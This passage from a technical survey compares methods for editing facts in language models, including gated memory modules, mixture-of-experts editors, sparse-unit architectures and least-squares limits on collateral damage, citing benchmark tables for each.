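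Looking for faults in particular editing methods has shown that several failures once blamed on editing in general were avoidable, but not that all failures are. NAS delays MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500, which shows that growing values caused the earlier collapse, but a slower process may cause the later one. The mathematical guarantee behind NAS only limits the size of the weights, and a weight matrix can lose every fact it holds without growing.

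Better evidence would be damage that levels off as edits accumulate, measured on the facts most at risk, such as those whose keys are close to the keys of edited facts. If the damage kept rising after every known repair, an undiscovered fault in the method could still be the cause. More repairs can't settle that question. Settling it requires calculating the least damage that any weight change that makes the edits must do.

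## The case for keeping edits in added modules

ROME, MEMIT and their repaired versions all write new facts into weights that the model also uses for old ones. Other methods freeze the original weights and store the edits in an added module. A router, which can be a simple rule or a small network, determines whether the module is used for each input. When it isn't, the model computes exactly what it computed before the edits.

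### What a gate adds

Suppose an edit adds a change Δ to a shared matrix W. As with AlphaEdit, no edit is possible once the protected keys use every direction. A router avoids this by multiplying the change by a gate, so that for an input with key k′

output = Wk′ + g(k′)Δk′

The gate g(k′) is 1 for inputs that the router links to an edit and 0 for all others. When it is 0, Δ has no effect, whatever its size or direction.

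For the three keys used earlier, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), a gate that opens only within a distance of 0.5 from the first key lets an edit change that fact and spare the other two, whose keys are 0.89 and 1.41 away. In principle, such gates can separate any number of keys, as long as no two are identical. Only two keys can be perpendicular in two dimensions, but a narrow enough gate can pick out any one of a million different keys on a circle.

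The gate has to close completely when the key is absent. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) installed an association in a model as a single extra unit with its own key and value. The unit initially had no threshold for switching off, so it added a constant vector even where its key was absent. With a threshold, its average activation away from the key fell from 0.42 to 0.004 in one model and from 0.12 to −0.03 in another.

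*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) measures how well a gate protects a model's replies to unrelated prompts. The method stores personal facts, such as the name of a user's dog, as vectors added to the model's hidden states. With a gate, about 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts matched the original model's token for token, in models of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Without the gate, 6% matched in the smaller model and 10% in the larger one.

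### Five designs

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which keeps the edits entirely outside the model, as a list of texts. A scope classifier estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model produces the answer. Otherwise, a second, smaller model produces it from the input and the text of the most relevant edit.

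Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier and the second model separately, on examples of what each edit should and shouldn't affect, including some hard cases. An edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister should also affect the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", even though that answer is the UK rather than Boris Johnson. But an edit to USS Lawrence's ship type should not affect the answer to a question about USS Sumner's type.

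GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), works inside the model at one layer. Each stored entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that reached the layer when the model made the mistake (in a text generator, the hidden state at the prompt's last token). The value is a vector tuned over 100 steps of gradient descent to produce the right answer. For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key and, if the input lies within that key's radius, replaces the layer's output with the stored value.

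GRACE gives a new edit its own entry, with a default radius, if the edit is far from every existing key. If the edit is near a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius to include it. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. In a T5 model with 60 million parameters, 1,000 zsRE edits needed only 137 entries. Afterwards, the model scored 0.96 on the edited questions, while its score on its original task fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Since GRACE changes no weights, that small loss must come from unrelated questions that fell inside a radius. Deleting a faulty entry undoes its edit completely.

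Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, argued that no earlier method could combine efficacy (which they call reliability), generalisation and locality over a long series of edits. They called this an "impossible triangle". Methods that change the original weights lose locality. GRACE preserves locality, but its edits rarely apply to paraphrases, and SERAC's second model is too small to generalise as well as the main one. They observed the triangle in test results rather than proving it, and they present WISE as a way to achieve all three properties.

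WISE copies the output matrix W of one MLP layer, in the later part of the model, and edits only the copy, W′. Its router runs on the size of the difference between the two outputs:

‖(W′ − W)k‖

Training pushes this number above 20 for edited prompts and below 5 for unrelated ones. WISE records the smallest value that any edit has produced and uses the copy only for inputs whose value exceeds it. To stop edits from overwriting one another, it splits them into groups, trains a random 20% of the copy's weights for each group, and merges the results. A variant keeps several copies and picks the one that responds most strongly.

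In *LEMoE*, Wang and Li (2024) started with an adapter containing four parallel MLPs, called experts, and ran only one for each input. They made 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2 7B in 100 batches. Nearly every batch scored 100% immediately after its own edit, but the final score was about 60%, and some of the earliest batches were close to zero. Later training had overwritten the experts. It had also changed the router, which often sent a prompt to a different expert from the one trained on it. Changing only the order of the edits could shift the final score by more than 20 points.

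LEMoE adds a new expert for each batch of edits and freezes the earlier ones. Each expert has a key vector, and the router picks the expert whose key best matches a processed average of the prompt's token embeddings. Clustering puts similar edits in the same batch, which makes the experts easier to tell apart. The published formula always selects an expert, even for an unrelated question, so LEMoE's high locality presumably depends on experts adding little to such inputs. Each batch also adds the parameters of a whole MLP, and the experiments stopped at five batches.

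*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) puts all edits in one added matrix that starts at zero. The matrix's output is added to the original layer's output. For each edit, MEMOIR averages the layer's activations over the prompt, subtracts the average from 100 irrelevant prompts, and finds the largest entries. A fixed shuffle turns their positions into a mask that selects 4,096 of the matrix's 14,336 columns in Llama 3 8B. Training changes only those columns, and MEMOIR stores the mask.

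A new prompt gets a mask in the same way. If its overlap with a stored mask reaches the threshold, MEMOIR switches on the columns of that earlier edit. Otherwise, the added matrix contributes nothing. The shuffle steers edits away from the columns for the strongest activations, which many prompts share.

### Scores and remaining interference

These are zsRE results, in per cent. The Llama 3 rows come from the MEMOIR paper, and the Llama 2 rows from the papers on WISE and LEMoE. The LEMoE edits were made in five batches of 200, which is easier than making them one at a time, as in the other rows.

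| Method | Model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 84 | 77 | 56 |
| GRACE | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| WISE | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 66 | 64 | 100 |
| MEMOIR | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 94 | 85 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GRACE | Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 99 | 28 | 100 |
| WISE | Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 43 | 41 | 100 |
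| MEMOIR | Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 87 | 78 | 98 |
| WISE | Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 77 | 72 | 100 |
| LEMoE | Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 100 |

The difference from AlphaEdit is very large, and much of it comes from the gate. Without the step that matches a prompt to a stored edit, MEMOIR's locality after 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 68%. WISE's locality fell from 100% to 72% without the training that separates edited prompts from unrelated ones. A separate module therefore protects the model only if it is reliably switched off for unrelated prompts.

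Locality here counts unchanged answers to questions unrelated to the edits. Any reasonable router can tell these questions from the edited ones. The scores show that modules protect distant knowledge well, but give almost no information about how well they protect knowledge closely related to the edits.

Edits still interfere with one another inside a module. After 3,000 edits to LLaMA-2 7B, the version of WISE with several copies averaged 73% across the three measures. A router that always chose the right copy would have raised this to 82%, so routing errors caused a good part of the loss. Even with that router, efficacy would have been 75%, meaning that a quarter of the edits would still have failed. REPAIR, a later extension of WISE described in *HoReN* (2026), tracks the accuracy of each group of edits and retrains the worst.

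MEMOIR's masks don't fully separate edits either. Each mask uses 29% of the columns, so two independent masks would share 29% of their columns, and after 15,000 edits, about 4,300 of them would have used a typical column. Efficacy falls slowly from 94% to 87%, which is about what such sharing might cause. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with a built-in memory, where edits didn't affect random unrelated facts but did affect some that used the same expert.

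### Too wide or too narrow

GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR all use the model's internal vectors to decide when an edit applies. Weight edits affect unrelated prompts because these same vectors are crowded together. Suppose a user has edited a prompt with key (1, 0). A paraphrase has key (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of 0.63, and a question about something else has key (0.96, −0.28), at a distance of 0.28. Any radius around the edited key that includes the paraphrase also includes the unrelated question.

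With a radius of 0.7, the edit works on the paraphrase but also changes the answer to the other question. With a radius of 0.2, it leaves that answer unchanged but fails on the paraphrase. No radius gets both right, because the other question is closer to the edit than the paraphrase is.

If the user starts with the wide radius and then edits the other question to give it a different answer, GRACE cuts both radii to 0.14, half the distance between the keys. Each edit then works on its own prompt, but the first no longer works on its paraphrase.

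The WISE paper reports this shrinkage in GRACE and attributes to it the method's poor generalisation, which was 8% after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2 7B. But the unedited model already scored 36% on zsRE, and a paraphrase that falls outside every radius gets the unedited model's answer, so such misses alone should have left the score near 36%. Some paraphrases probably fell inside the radius of a different edit. Locality tests that use unrelated questions can't detect this kind of leak.

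WISE's router is more closely related to the overlap coefficient. For a single ROME edit, the size WISE measures would be |p| times the length of δ, which is how far the edit would move the other fact. So the gate blocks the thousands of small overlaps a weight edit would cause but lets the few large ones through. GRACE gives any input inside its radius the whole stored value, so a partial overlap becomes a complete one. WISE's threshold can only fall as edits accumulate, because it follows the weakest response any edit has produced.

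Yan and colleagues argue that a model's internal representations make poor keys. In LLaMA-2, rewording a subject pushed its keys apart. So did putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, which reduced the normalised similarity to the edited key from 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.9.

They then searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. The nearest passage to the BMW Z3 ended with "The Toyota Celica", another car. The nearest to Emmitt Smith, an American football player, ended with the name of a baseball pitcher. These matches are understandable, but an edit to one athlete shouldn't affect another.

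Their remedy is a small gated network that moves the keys of reworded subjects towards the edited key. With ROME on LLaMA-2 7B, it raised success on rephrased subjects from 61% to 88% for wordings used in its training, and from 63% to 76% for new ones. Locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. Raising the gate's threshold improved locality, but beyond a point it made the edits less robust to rewording. Yan and colleagues tested only single edits, so it's unclear how well many such networks would work together.

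This remedy works because a fixed radius uses only distance, and the vectors can contain other useful information. In the small example, a rule that also required the second entry of the key to be above −0.1 would accept the paraphrase and reject the other question. SERAC's classifier compares the texts themselves without using the edited model's representations, but it needs training examples of what each kind of edit should affect.

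GRACE and MEMOIR also have an advantage over ROME that crowding doesn't remove. Their keys are taken at the end of the prompt or averaged over it, so unlike ROME's, they reflect the question as well as the subject. A router could in principle apply an edit about the Space Needle's location when a prompt asks where it is, but not when a prompt asks how tall it is. Including the question in the key also makes paraphrases harder to recognise, because a new wording changes more of what the router compares.

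Recent results show both kinds of routing error on nearby facts. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in memory entries that short token sequences activate. After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, 98% of 4,000 new paraphrases activated an entry for the right fact, and at least 97% of those succeeded. The remaining 2% of paraphrases made up half of all failures. On 20,000 neighbourhood prompts, an edited entry was active for 92% of the answers that changed from right to wrong. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) treats leakage as a separate problem and trains a second adapter to suppress edits on inputs they shouldn't affect.

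### Four topics in a medical model

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) compares editors, including BalancEdit and LoRA, on models that answer questions about medical images. BalancEdit, a relative of GRACE, sets each edit's radius using a reworded question that should trigger the edit and a black image that should not. LoRA trains small additions to the weights and applies them to every input.

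In one experiment, the researchers edited HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B on brain and lung cases only, then measured how far the average representation of each of four topics had moved. LoRA moved all four, including abdomen and heart, while BalancEdit moved almost only the two edited topics. LoRA also keeps its additions in a separate module and leaves the original weights frozen, so the main difference is that it has no gate. When the researchers put LoRA's additions behind BalancEdit's gate, they got better overall results than with either method alone.

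However, averages over whole topics obscure large differences between tests. On the researchers' benchmark of 16,276 questions, the same model kept 55% of its correct answers to other questions about an edited image after BalancEdit, and 7% after LoRA. But when asked the edited question about unrelated images, it kept 34% after BalancEdit and 59% after LoRA. LoRA did better on this second test in all four medical models, probably because an identical question brings the input most of the way to the stored key, whatever the image shows.

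Embeddings are tightly crowded in these models, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 across 1.5 million pairs, so even unrelated cases have similar embeddings. A small change in an edit's radius can therefore bring many cases within its reach or exclude them. Zhu and colleagues found that edits rarely activated when the radius was too small, and that unrelated edits merged when it was too large. The best radius differed so much between models that one tuned for LLaVA-Med could fail in BioMed-Qwen.

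Failing to correct related cases and changing correct answers are both serious errors in a clinic. Edits based on patients with one finding often failed when the same finding appeared alongside others. In LLaVA-Med, BalancEdit corrected 23% of such cases and LoRA corrected 68%. Another edit correctly taught a model to report consolidation (a sign of fluid or infection in the lung) on a patient's scan. Three months later the patient was healthy, but the edited model reported consolidation on the new scan, which the unedited model had read correctly.

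### Facts the model can't use

Even if the gate opens at the right time, the model may not be able to reason with the stored fact. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE changes each behaviour in isolation. If an edit changes the model's answer for the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, its answer for the second-to-last pandemic won't change.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* shows that such storage can be shallow. When users asked for their dog's name, a typical reply with the memory at full strength was "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". On yes/no questions about the stored facts, the models scored 94% when the prompt stated the facts, but the memory never raised them above 50%, their score without it. Tracing the stored vector through the layers showed that it became the word "Pepper" only in the last sixth of the network, probably too late for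 other layers to use it in reasoning.

Modules trained inside the network may do better. MEMOIR, for example, beat the other editors in its comparison on RippleEdits, which tests whether a model gets the consequences of an edit right. SERAC avoids the problem differently, because its second model reads the edit as text and can learn during training to answer questions that follow from it.

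## The case for models built from separable parts

An added module leaves the model's original memory as crowded as before. A more ambitious proposal is to build or train the model so that it stores its knowledge in parts that can be changed one at a time. Many recent models already appear to have such parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs (experts) instead of one large one, and only a few of them run for each token. If each fact were stored in its own few experts, editing it would damage little else.

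### Experts as memories

A router scores each expert by taking the dot product of the token's hidden state u with a stored vector eₙ for that expert. It runs the experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights gₙ that add up to 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of its 32 experts per layer.

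Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, treat each expert as a key-value memory of its own. Expert n computes a key kₙ from u, and its output matrix Wₙ returns a value for that key. The layer's output is the weighted sum over the experts that ran:

v = Σ gₙWₙkₙ

Placing the weighted keys end to end gives one long vector, ψ = (g₁k₁, g₂k₂, …), which is zero wherever an expert didn't run. The whole layer then acts as a single linear memory with ψ as its key, so the overlap coefficient still applies. If an editor ignores C and makes the smallest weight change that moves one fact, a second fact moves by the fraction

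(Σ gₙg′ₙ kₙ·k′ₙ) / (Σ gₙ² kₙ·kₙ)

Only experts that both facts use contribute to the numerator. Suppose the edited fact uses experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and all keys have length 1. A fact that uses experts 3 and 4 has zero overlap with it, however similar the two facts are. If a fact uses experts 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 each, and its key in expert 2 has a dot product of 0.8 with the edited fact's key, the overlap is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.52, or about 0.31. If both facts use the same experts with the same weights, and their keys have a dot product of 0.8 in each expert, the overlap is 0.8, as in an ordinary layer.

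Qwen's router chooses 8 of 128 experts. If it chose at random, about 59% of pairs of facts would have no expert in common. But routers compare directions, so facts with similar hidden states are likely to go to the same experts. These are also the facts that an edit is most likely to damage. When an editor reads the key at the end of the subject's name, as ROME and MEMIT do, separate experts don't protect one fact about a subject from an edit to another, because both facts use the same keys and experts.

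### Edits that change the routing

Experts also create a kind of damage that ordinary models don't have. An edit in one layer changes the hidden states that reach the routers above it. If two experts' scores are 1.00 and 0.98 and only one of them can run, lowering the higher score by 0.03 replaces one memory with another. Gu and colleagues call this routing distribution shift. For small changes, they approximate the shift in the routing weights as

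δg ≈ J Eᵀ δu

where δu is the change in the hidden state, E holds the routers' vectors eₙ as columns, and J measures how sensitive the weights are to the scores. Only the part of δu that lies along the routers' vectors has any effect.

Gu and colleagues designed MoEEdit to keep δu at zero for facts that should stay the same. It applies AlphaEdit's null-space projection to each expert separately. The keys it protects come from a sample of 100,000 texts.

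Solving for all the experts at once requires inverting a matrix whose size grows with the number of experts. In a synthetic test, this became impractical beyond about 60 experts. MoEEdit instead solves for one expert at a time, in random order, holding the others fixed and skipping any that the current edits don't use. Each step is a small least-squares problem, and 4 to 10 passes were enough.

Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in batches of 50 and compared MoEEdit with methods designed for ordinary models, including fine-tuning and an editor called UnKE. These are the CounterFact results, in per cent:

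| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | UnKE | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
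| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

MoEEdit lost only about 3.5 points of locality on each model. But on GPT-OSS, its edits failed on more than half of the paraphrases, and plain fine-tuning scored 14 points higher on them. On zsRE, MoEEdit's efficacy was 84% on Qwen and 82% on GPT-OSS, and locality did not fall on either model. The comparison doesn't include MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so it doesn't show how much the method gains over the best editors for ordinary models. The scores also don't measure general abilities or other facts about the edited subject.

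Gu and colleagues measured routing shift by dividing the number of experts chosen both before and after editing by the number chosen at either time. Replacing one of eight experts gives 7/9, or 78%. In the layers of Qwen above the edits, MoEEdit's overlap was 87% to 90%, so an average of about 0.5 of the eight experts changed. With the adapted methods, the overlap was 16% to 54%, so between two and six of the eight changed.

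The projection accounts for only part of that difference, because the overlap was still 73% to 74% without it. The projection is also supposed to leave the routing of unedited facts alone, but those facts had almost the same overlap as the edited ones. Its protection is only approximate, as it is in AlphaEdit.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from routing. UnKE and a constrained form of fine-tuning left similar expert overlap, mostly between 42% and 54%, but UnKE scored 48% on locality and fine-tuning scored 71%. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuning edits were in different layers in the two tests, but routing shift looks like one of several sources of damage.

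### What experts have in common

Experts in the same layer may not be fully separate. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, argue that they share a good deal of structure because they were trained together. Their faster editing method, MoTE, stacks the experts' output matrices into a three-dimensional block of numbers and extracts a small set of patterns that can approximately rebuild them all. It then allows only edits that combine those patterns, which leaves far fewer numbers to solve for. MoTE also solves for them only once, at the highest edited layer, and gives the layers below scaled-down versions of the solution.

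Maksimov and colleagues compared MoTE with MoEEdit and a version of their own method that treats the experts as independent. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits to each model and timed only the weight update, not the search for new values. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a newer model with 256 experts per layer. Each token uses 8 of them, plus one shared expert that always runs.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Seconds |
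|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 477 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | independent experts | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 | 82 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 77 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 717 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | independent experts | 82.3 | 54.4 | 81.3 | 121 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 113 |

MoTE was about six times as fast as MoEEdit on both Qwen models, but the quality of its edits was somewhat lower. On those models, using the shared patterns raised generalisation by 13 to 14 points and lowered locality by 4 to 6, compared with treating the experts as independent. We would expect this trade-off if the patterns common to many experts spread an edit to other facts as well as to new wordings. The trade-off did not appear on GPT-OSS-20B, where the shared patterns raised efficacy, slightly lowered generalisation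 and left locality unchanged.

Having more experts did not improve locality either. Qwen3.6 has twice as many experts per layer as Qwen3, yet MoEEdit lowered its locality by 8 points, from 85.9%, and lowered Qwen3's by only 1 point in the same tests. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that more experts make locality worse. The experts are meant to give a model more parameters without more computation per token, and their training did not require them to hold separate facts.

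### Choosing where knowledge goes

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a designer decide in advance which weights will hold which knowledge. Ordinary training uses the gradient from each example to adjust every weight. Gradient routing sets parts of that gradient to zero, so that examples about a chosen topic adjust only a chosen region of the network. Texts about virology, for instance, might update only a block of extra hidden units. Deleting that block after training should then remove most of what the model knows about virology.

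This suits removing a whole topic better than correcting one fact. Someone has to define the topics before training, and all the facts inside a region still share its weights, so they can overlap as they would in any other MLP. The masks also restrict only what the model learns from each example. The model still uses every weight on every input, so later layers can come to depend on the virology block's output, and changing the block can then affect other topics.

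### A memory with 128 compartments

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (June 2026) tests a finer division in small models trained on an invented world of 2,000 entities and about 40,000 facts. The main model, with roughly 87 million parameters, passes each input through the same three layers four times and reads from a memory of 128 experts after each of the first three passes. Each expert holds about 312 facts.

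The facts are localised. When the model retrieves one, a single expert receives 93% to 98% of the routing weight. Suppressing that expert on every pass cut recall of the fact to 17% on average, while suppressing a different expert had no effect. The memory is not fully separate from the rest of the network, however, because the model still recalled a third of its facts with the whole memory switched off.

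Each expert has 320 hidden units, and each unit has its own row of output weights. An edit changes only the row for the unit most active for the fact. On facts that the model already recalled with high confidence, every edit succeeded, and the model gave the right new answer to 98.9% of two-step questions that depended on the edited fact. Edits carry over to these questions because the model looks up one fact and then the next, using the same stored copy of each fact as for a direct question.

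On a harder set of facts, chosen to allow comparison between models, propagation was 78% to 92% across five training runs. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, it was 0% to 3%. Adding the same memory to that transformer raised propagation to between 71% and 96%, so the improvement comes from the memory rather than the repeated passes.

The gain was in propagation, not in locality. Edits to the ordinary transformer changed none of a fixed set of 50 unrelated facts, while edits to the model with the memory changed 1.5% of them. Facts in the same expert as the edited one fared much worse. Between 6% and 30% of them changed, depending on the training run. The closer a fact's hidden state was to the edited fact's, the more often it changed:

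| Cosine similarity to the edited fact | Facts in the same expert that changed |
|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

The overlap account predicts this pattern for an ordinary layer, and here it appears inside a single compartment. Editing all 320 rows, as ROME would, changed 78% to 92% of the facts in the expert without making the edit any more successful.

A test on random facts can easily miss this. In one such test, only about 0.1% of facts changed. The average damage within an expert was about 15%, or some 45 of its 312 facts, which is also about 0.1% of the facts in the whole world. Almost all the damage could therefore have fallen on one expert. In the other test, the figure was 1.5%, which would amount to 600 facts. That is more than the 312 in one expert, so some damage probably reached other experts.

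The same study also tested 13 larger experts with about 3,077 facts each. Changes to unrelated facts rose from 1.5% to about 5%, and propagation fell from 86% to 78%. Dividing the memory into smaller experts therefore reduces the number of facts that an edit can easily damage. Facts within each expert still overlap, though, and routing by similarity will tend to put the facts most likely to overlap in the same expert.

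The loss in ability looks small so far. In a separate test on web text, with models of about 124 million parameters, the version with repeated passes and a memory had a perplexity of 21.7, compared with 21.2 for an ordinary transformer. Nobody has shown that facts learned from natural text would be stored in single experts as neatly as these artificial ones were.

### One unit for one association

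The smallest part available is a single hidden unit. *Through the Looking Glass*, from September 2026, shows that an ordinary 12-layer model with the design of GPT-2 small has spare units. The experiment took two common tokens at random, A and B, and tried to make the model produce B after A by rewriting the unit that was least active on ordinary text. The unit's new key was the average state that its layer receives when A is the current token, and its new value was the direction that makes B more likely.

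After the change, B rose from 578th place to first in the model's predictions after A, while its rank elsewhere barely moved, from 778th to 782nd. Loss on other text rose by 0.25%. Bringing B into the top ten added 0.0016 to the loss with the single unit, compared with 0.068 with ROME's formula and an equally simple value. These results come from good settings, and across many depths and strengths, only 32% of the edits brought B into the top ten after A without promoting it elsewhere or raising the loss by 10% or more.

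Edits to earlier layers spread more to other positions in a text. Adding a vector at some positions changed the other positions 40% as much as the edited ones when it was added before the first layer, and 4% as much when it was added before the last. An early change passes through more attention layers, which can copy it to other positions.

A spare unit is a good place to store a new association, but most edits replace one already in the model, which may be spread over many units. Each new association also uses up a spare unit, so the method would eventually run out of them.

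### Fewer readers for each concept

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) instead trains models so that their existing units are easier to edit. The models have 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and each version was trained only once. Every hidden unit combines two detectors, A and B, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The unit computes either AB, which is high when both are active, or A(1 − B), which is high when A is active and B isn't. Extra training penalties push the detectors' outputs towards 0 or 1 and stop them from being the same for every input. The resulting model did about as well as an ordinary one on language tests.

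Oskin edited a unit by adding a token's vector to its output weights, so that the model would favour that token whenever the unit was active. The edits were set to be equally effective in both kinds of model. Oskin measured collateral damage as the change in predictions at positions where the unit was inactive. In the model built from separable parts, this damage was 184 times smaller than in the ordinary model in layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) and 52 times smaller in layers 9 to 11. In the first three layers there was hardly any difference between the models.

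These ratios exaggerate the benefit. Averaged over all positions, including those where the unit was active, the total change was only 1.4 times smaller, though a larger share of it occurred where the unit was active. Each test also promoted only a single token, so it is weak evidence about whether changing one fact would leave similar facts unchanged.

Even with clear detectors, the model had many copies of the same concept, so changing a concept meant editing a median of 562 units that were active together. On average, 21 later units took input from each concept, and as many as 1,200 did for the most widely used ones. An edit disturbs all of these later units, and the damage to other predictions grew as the edits got stronger.

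Oskin then added a training penalty on the correlation between detectors:

penalty = λ × average of Rᵢⱼ² over all pairs of different detectors

where Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between detectors i and j over a batch of text. The penalty works against shared concepts, because a detector that serves several purposes is active whenever any of them is, and so correlates with others. At the strongest setting, the average correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.016 and the average number of readers from 21 to 1.4. A concept now sat on one unit, and damage stayed at about 0.0001 however strong the edit was.

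Across all editable units, the penalty reduced the worst damage without improving the best results. Damage reached about 0.1 at the worst units in the earlier model, but never exceeded about 0.003 with the penalty. Typical damage with the penalty was about 0.0005, though, roughly ten times that of the earlier model's clearest units. Oskin attributes the improvement to the smaller number of readers. That is plausible, but the penalty also changed what the units detect and raised the number of inputs they combine from about 2 to 15, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

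The penalty didn't lower scores on ordinary language tests. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 23.9% with it and 23.2% without. Oskin warns that the penalty may still do harm that these tests don't measure, since shared concepts may be what lets a model combine familiar ideas in new ways. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* gives a reason to take the warning seriously. In its artificial world, deleting a random quarter of the memory's expert weights left recall of single facts at 99.7% but reduced accuracy on new two-step combinations from 81% to 52%.

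## How much damage no weight edit can avoid

Better editing methods have already removed much of the damage, and it isn't clear how much more they could remove. If facts share directions, every method must leave some damage. Least squares gives a lower limit on the damage from any change to one layer's output matrix, and for a typical fact that limit is well under 1% of the edit. Two papers from 2026 claim stricter limits, while a third argues that keys are already so close to perpendicular that the usual protection is unnecessary.

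### The least-squares floor

Suppose a layer stores n facts whose keys have d entries, and an edit must move fact i by exactly δ. Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over all n stored keys, and let Δ be any change to W for which Δkᵢ = δ. One row of Δ, written as a vector a, changes one entry of the layer's output, by a·kⱼ for fact j. The squares of these changes, summed over all facts, come to aᵀCa. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

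(a·kᵢ)² ≤ (aᵀCa)(kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Write hᵢ for kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ. Because a·kᵢ must equal one entry of δ, the row causes a total squared change of at least that entry squared, divided by hᵢ. Adding up the rows gives at least ‖δ‖²/hᵢ, the total found earlier for a ROME edit. The edited fact itself accounts for ‖δ‖², so the other facts must share at least

‖δ‖²(1/hᵢ − 1)

ROME therefore reaches this floor exactly if its C covers the stored keys.

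Statisticians call hᵢ a leverage score. *Kernel quadrature with DPPs* (2019), a paper on numerical integration, gives the same formula and notes that the score lies between 0 and 1. *Sample Efficient Toeplitz Covariance Estimation* (2019) explains that an item's score is high when some vector has a large squared product with that item and small ones with the rest, which is the property an editor needs in the row a.

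In the three-key example, the leverage scores are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.68. The first score gives a floor of 0.22‖δ‖², which matches the disturbance to the other two facts found earlier. Editing the second fact, whose key lies between the other two, must disturb those facts by at least ‖δ‖² in total.

The three scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In general, the scores add up to d because their sum is the trace of C⁻¹C, so the average score over n facts is d/n. If there are no more facts than dimensions and no key is a combination of the others, every score is 1 and the floor is zero. The floor rises when there are more facts than dimensions. If every edit is equally large, the floor averages at least ‖δ‖²(n/d − 1) over all the facts a user might edit.

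Repeated keys increase the minimum damage much further. If five stored facts have the same key, each has a leverage score of at most 0.2, and changing one by δ also changes each of the other four by δ, for a total squared disturbance of at least 4‖δ‖². Several facts about one subject share a key in this way when an editor takes the key from the end of the subject's name.

Liu and colleagues solve the same problem for several edits at once in their paper on the "covariance trap". The best change is R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, where K holds the edited keys and R the wanted changes. The inverse in the middle doesn't exist if two of the keys are identical or there are more edits than dimensions. One matrix in GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 entries, therefore can't set more than 16,384 freely chosen values exactly.

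### The size of the floor

If a layer with GPT-J's 16,384 dimensions stores twice as many facts, 32,768, a typical leverage score is 0.5. Editing a fact with that score forces the other facts to share a total squared change of ‖δ‖². If this change is spread evenly, each of them moves by 1/√32,767 of the edit, or about 0.55%.

Storing more facts raises the total but also spreads it over more facts, so the typical shift can never exceed 1/√d, or 0.78%. With a million facts, the typical shift is 0.77%.

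| Edits | Typical shift, 32,768 facts | Typical shift, 1,000,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.77% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 77% |

These numbers are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that the edits are equally large and that the edited facts have average leverage. Like the earlier estimate for random overlaps, it also assumes that the shifts are unrelated to one another, so their total grows with the square root of the number of edits.

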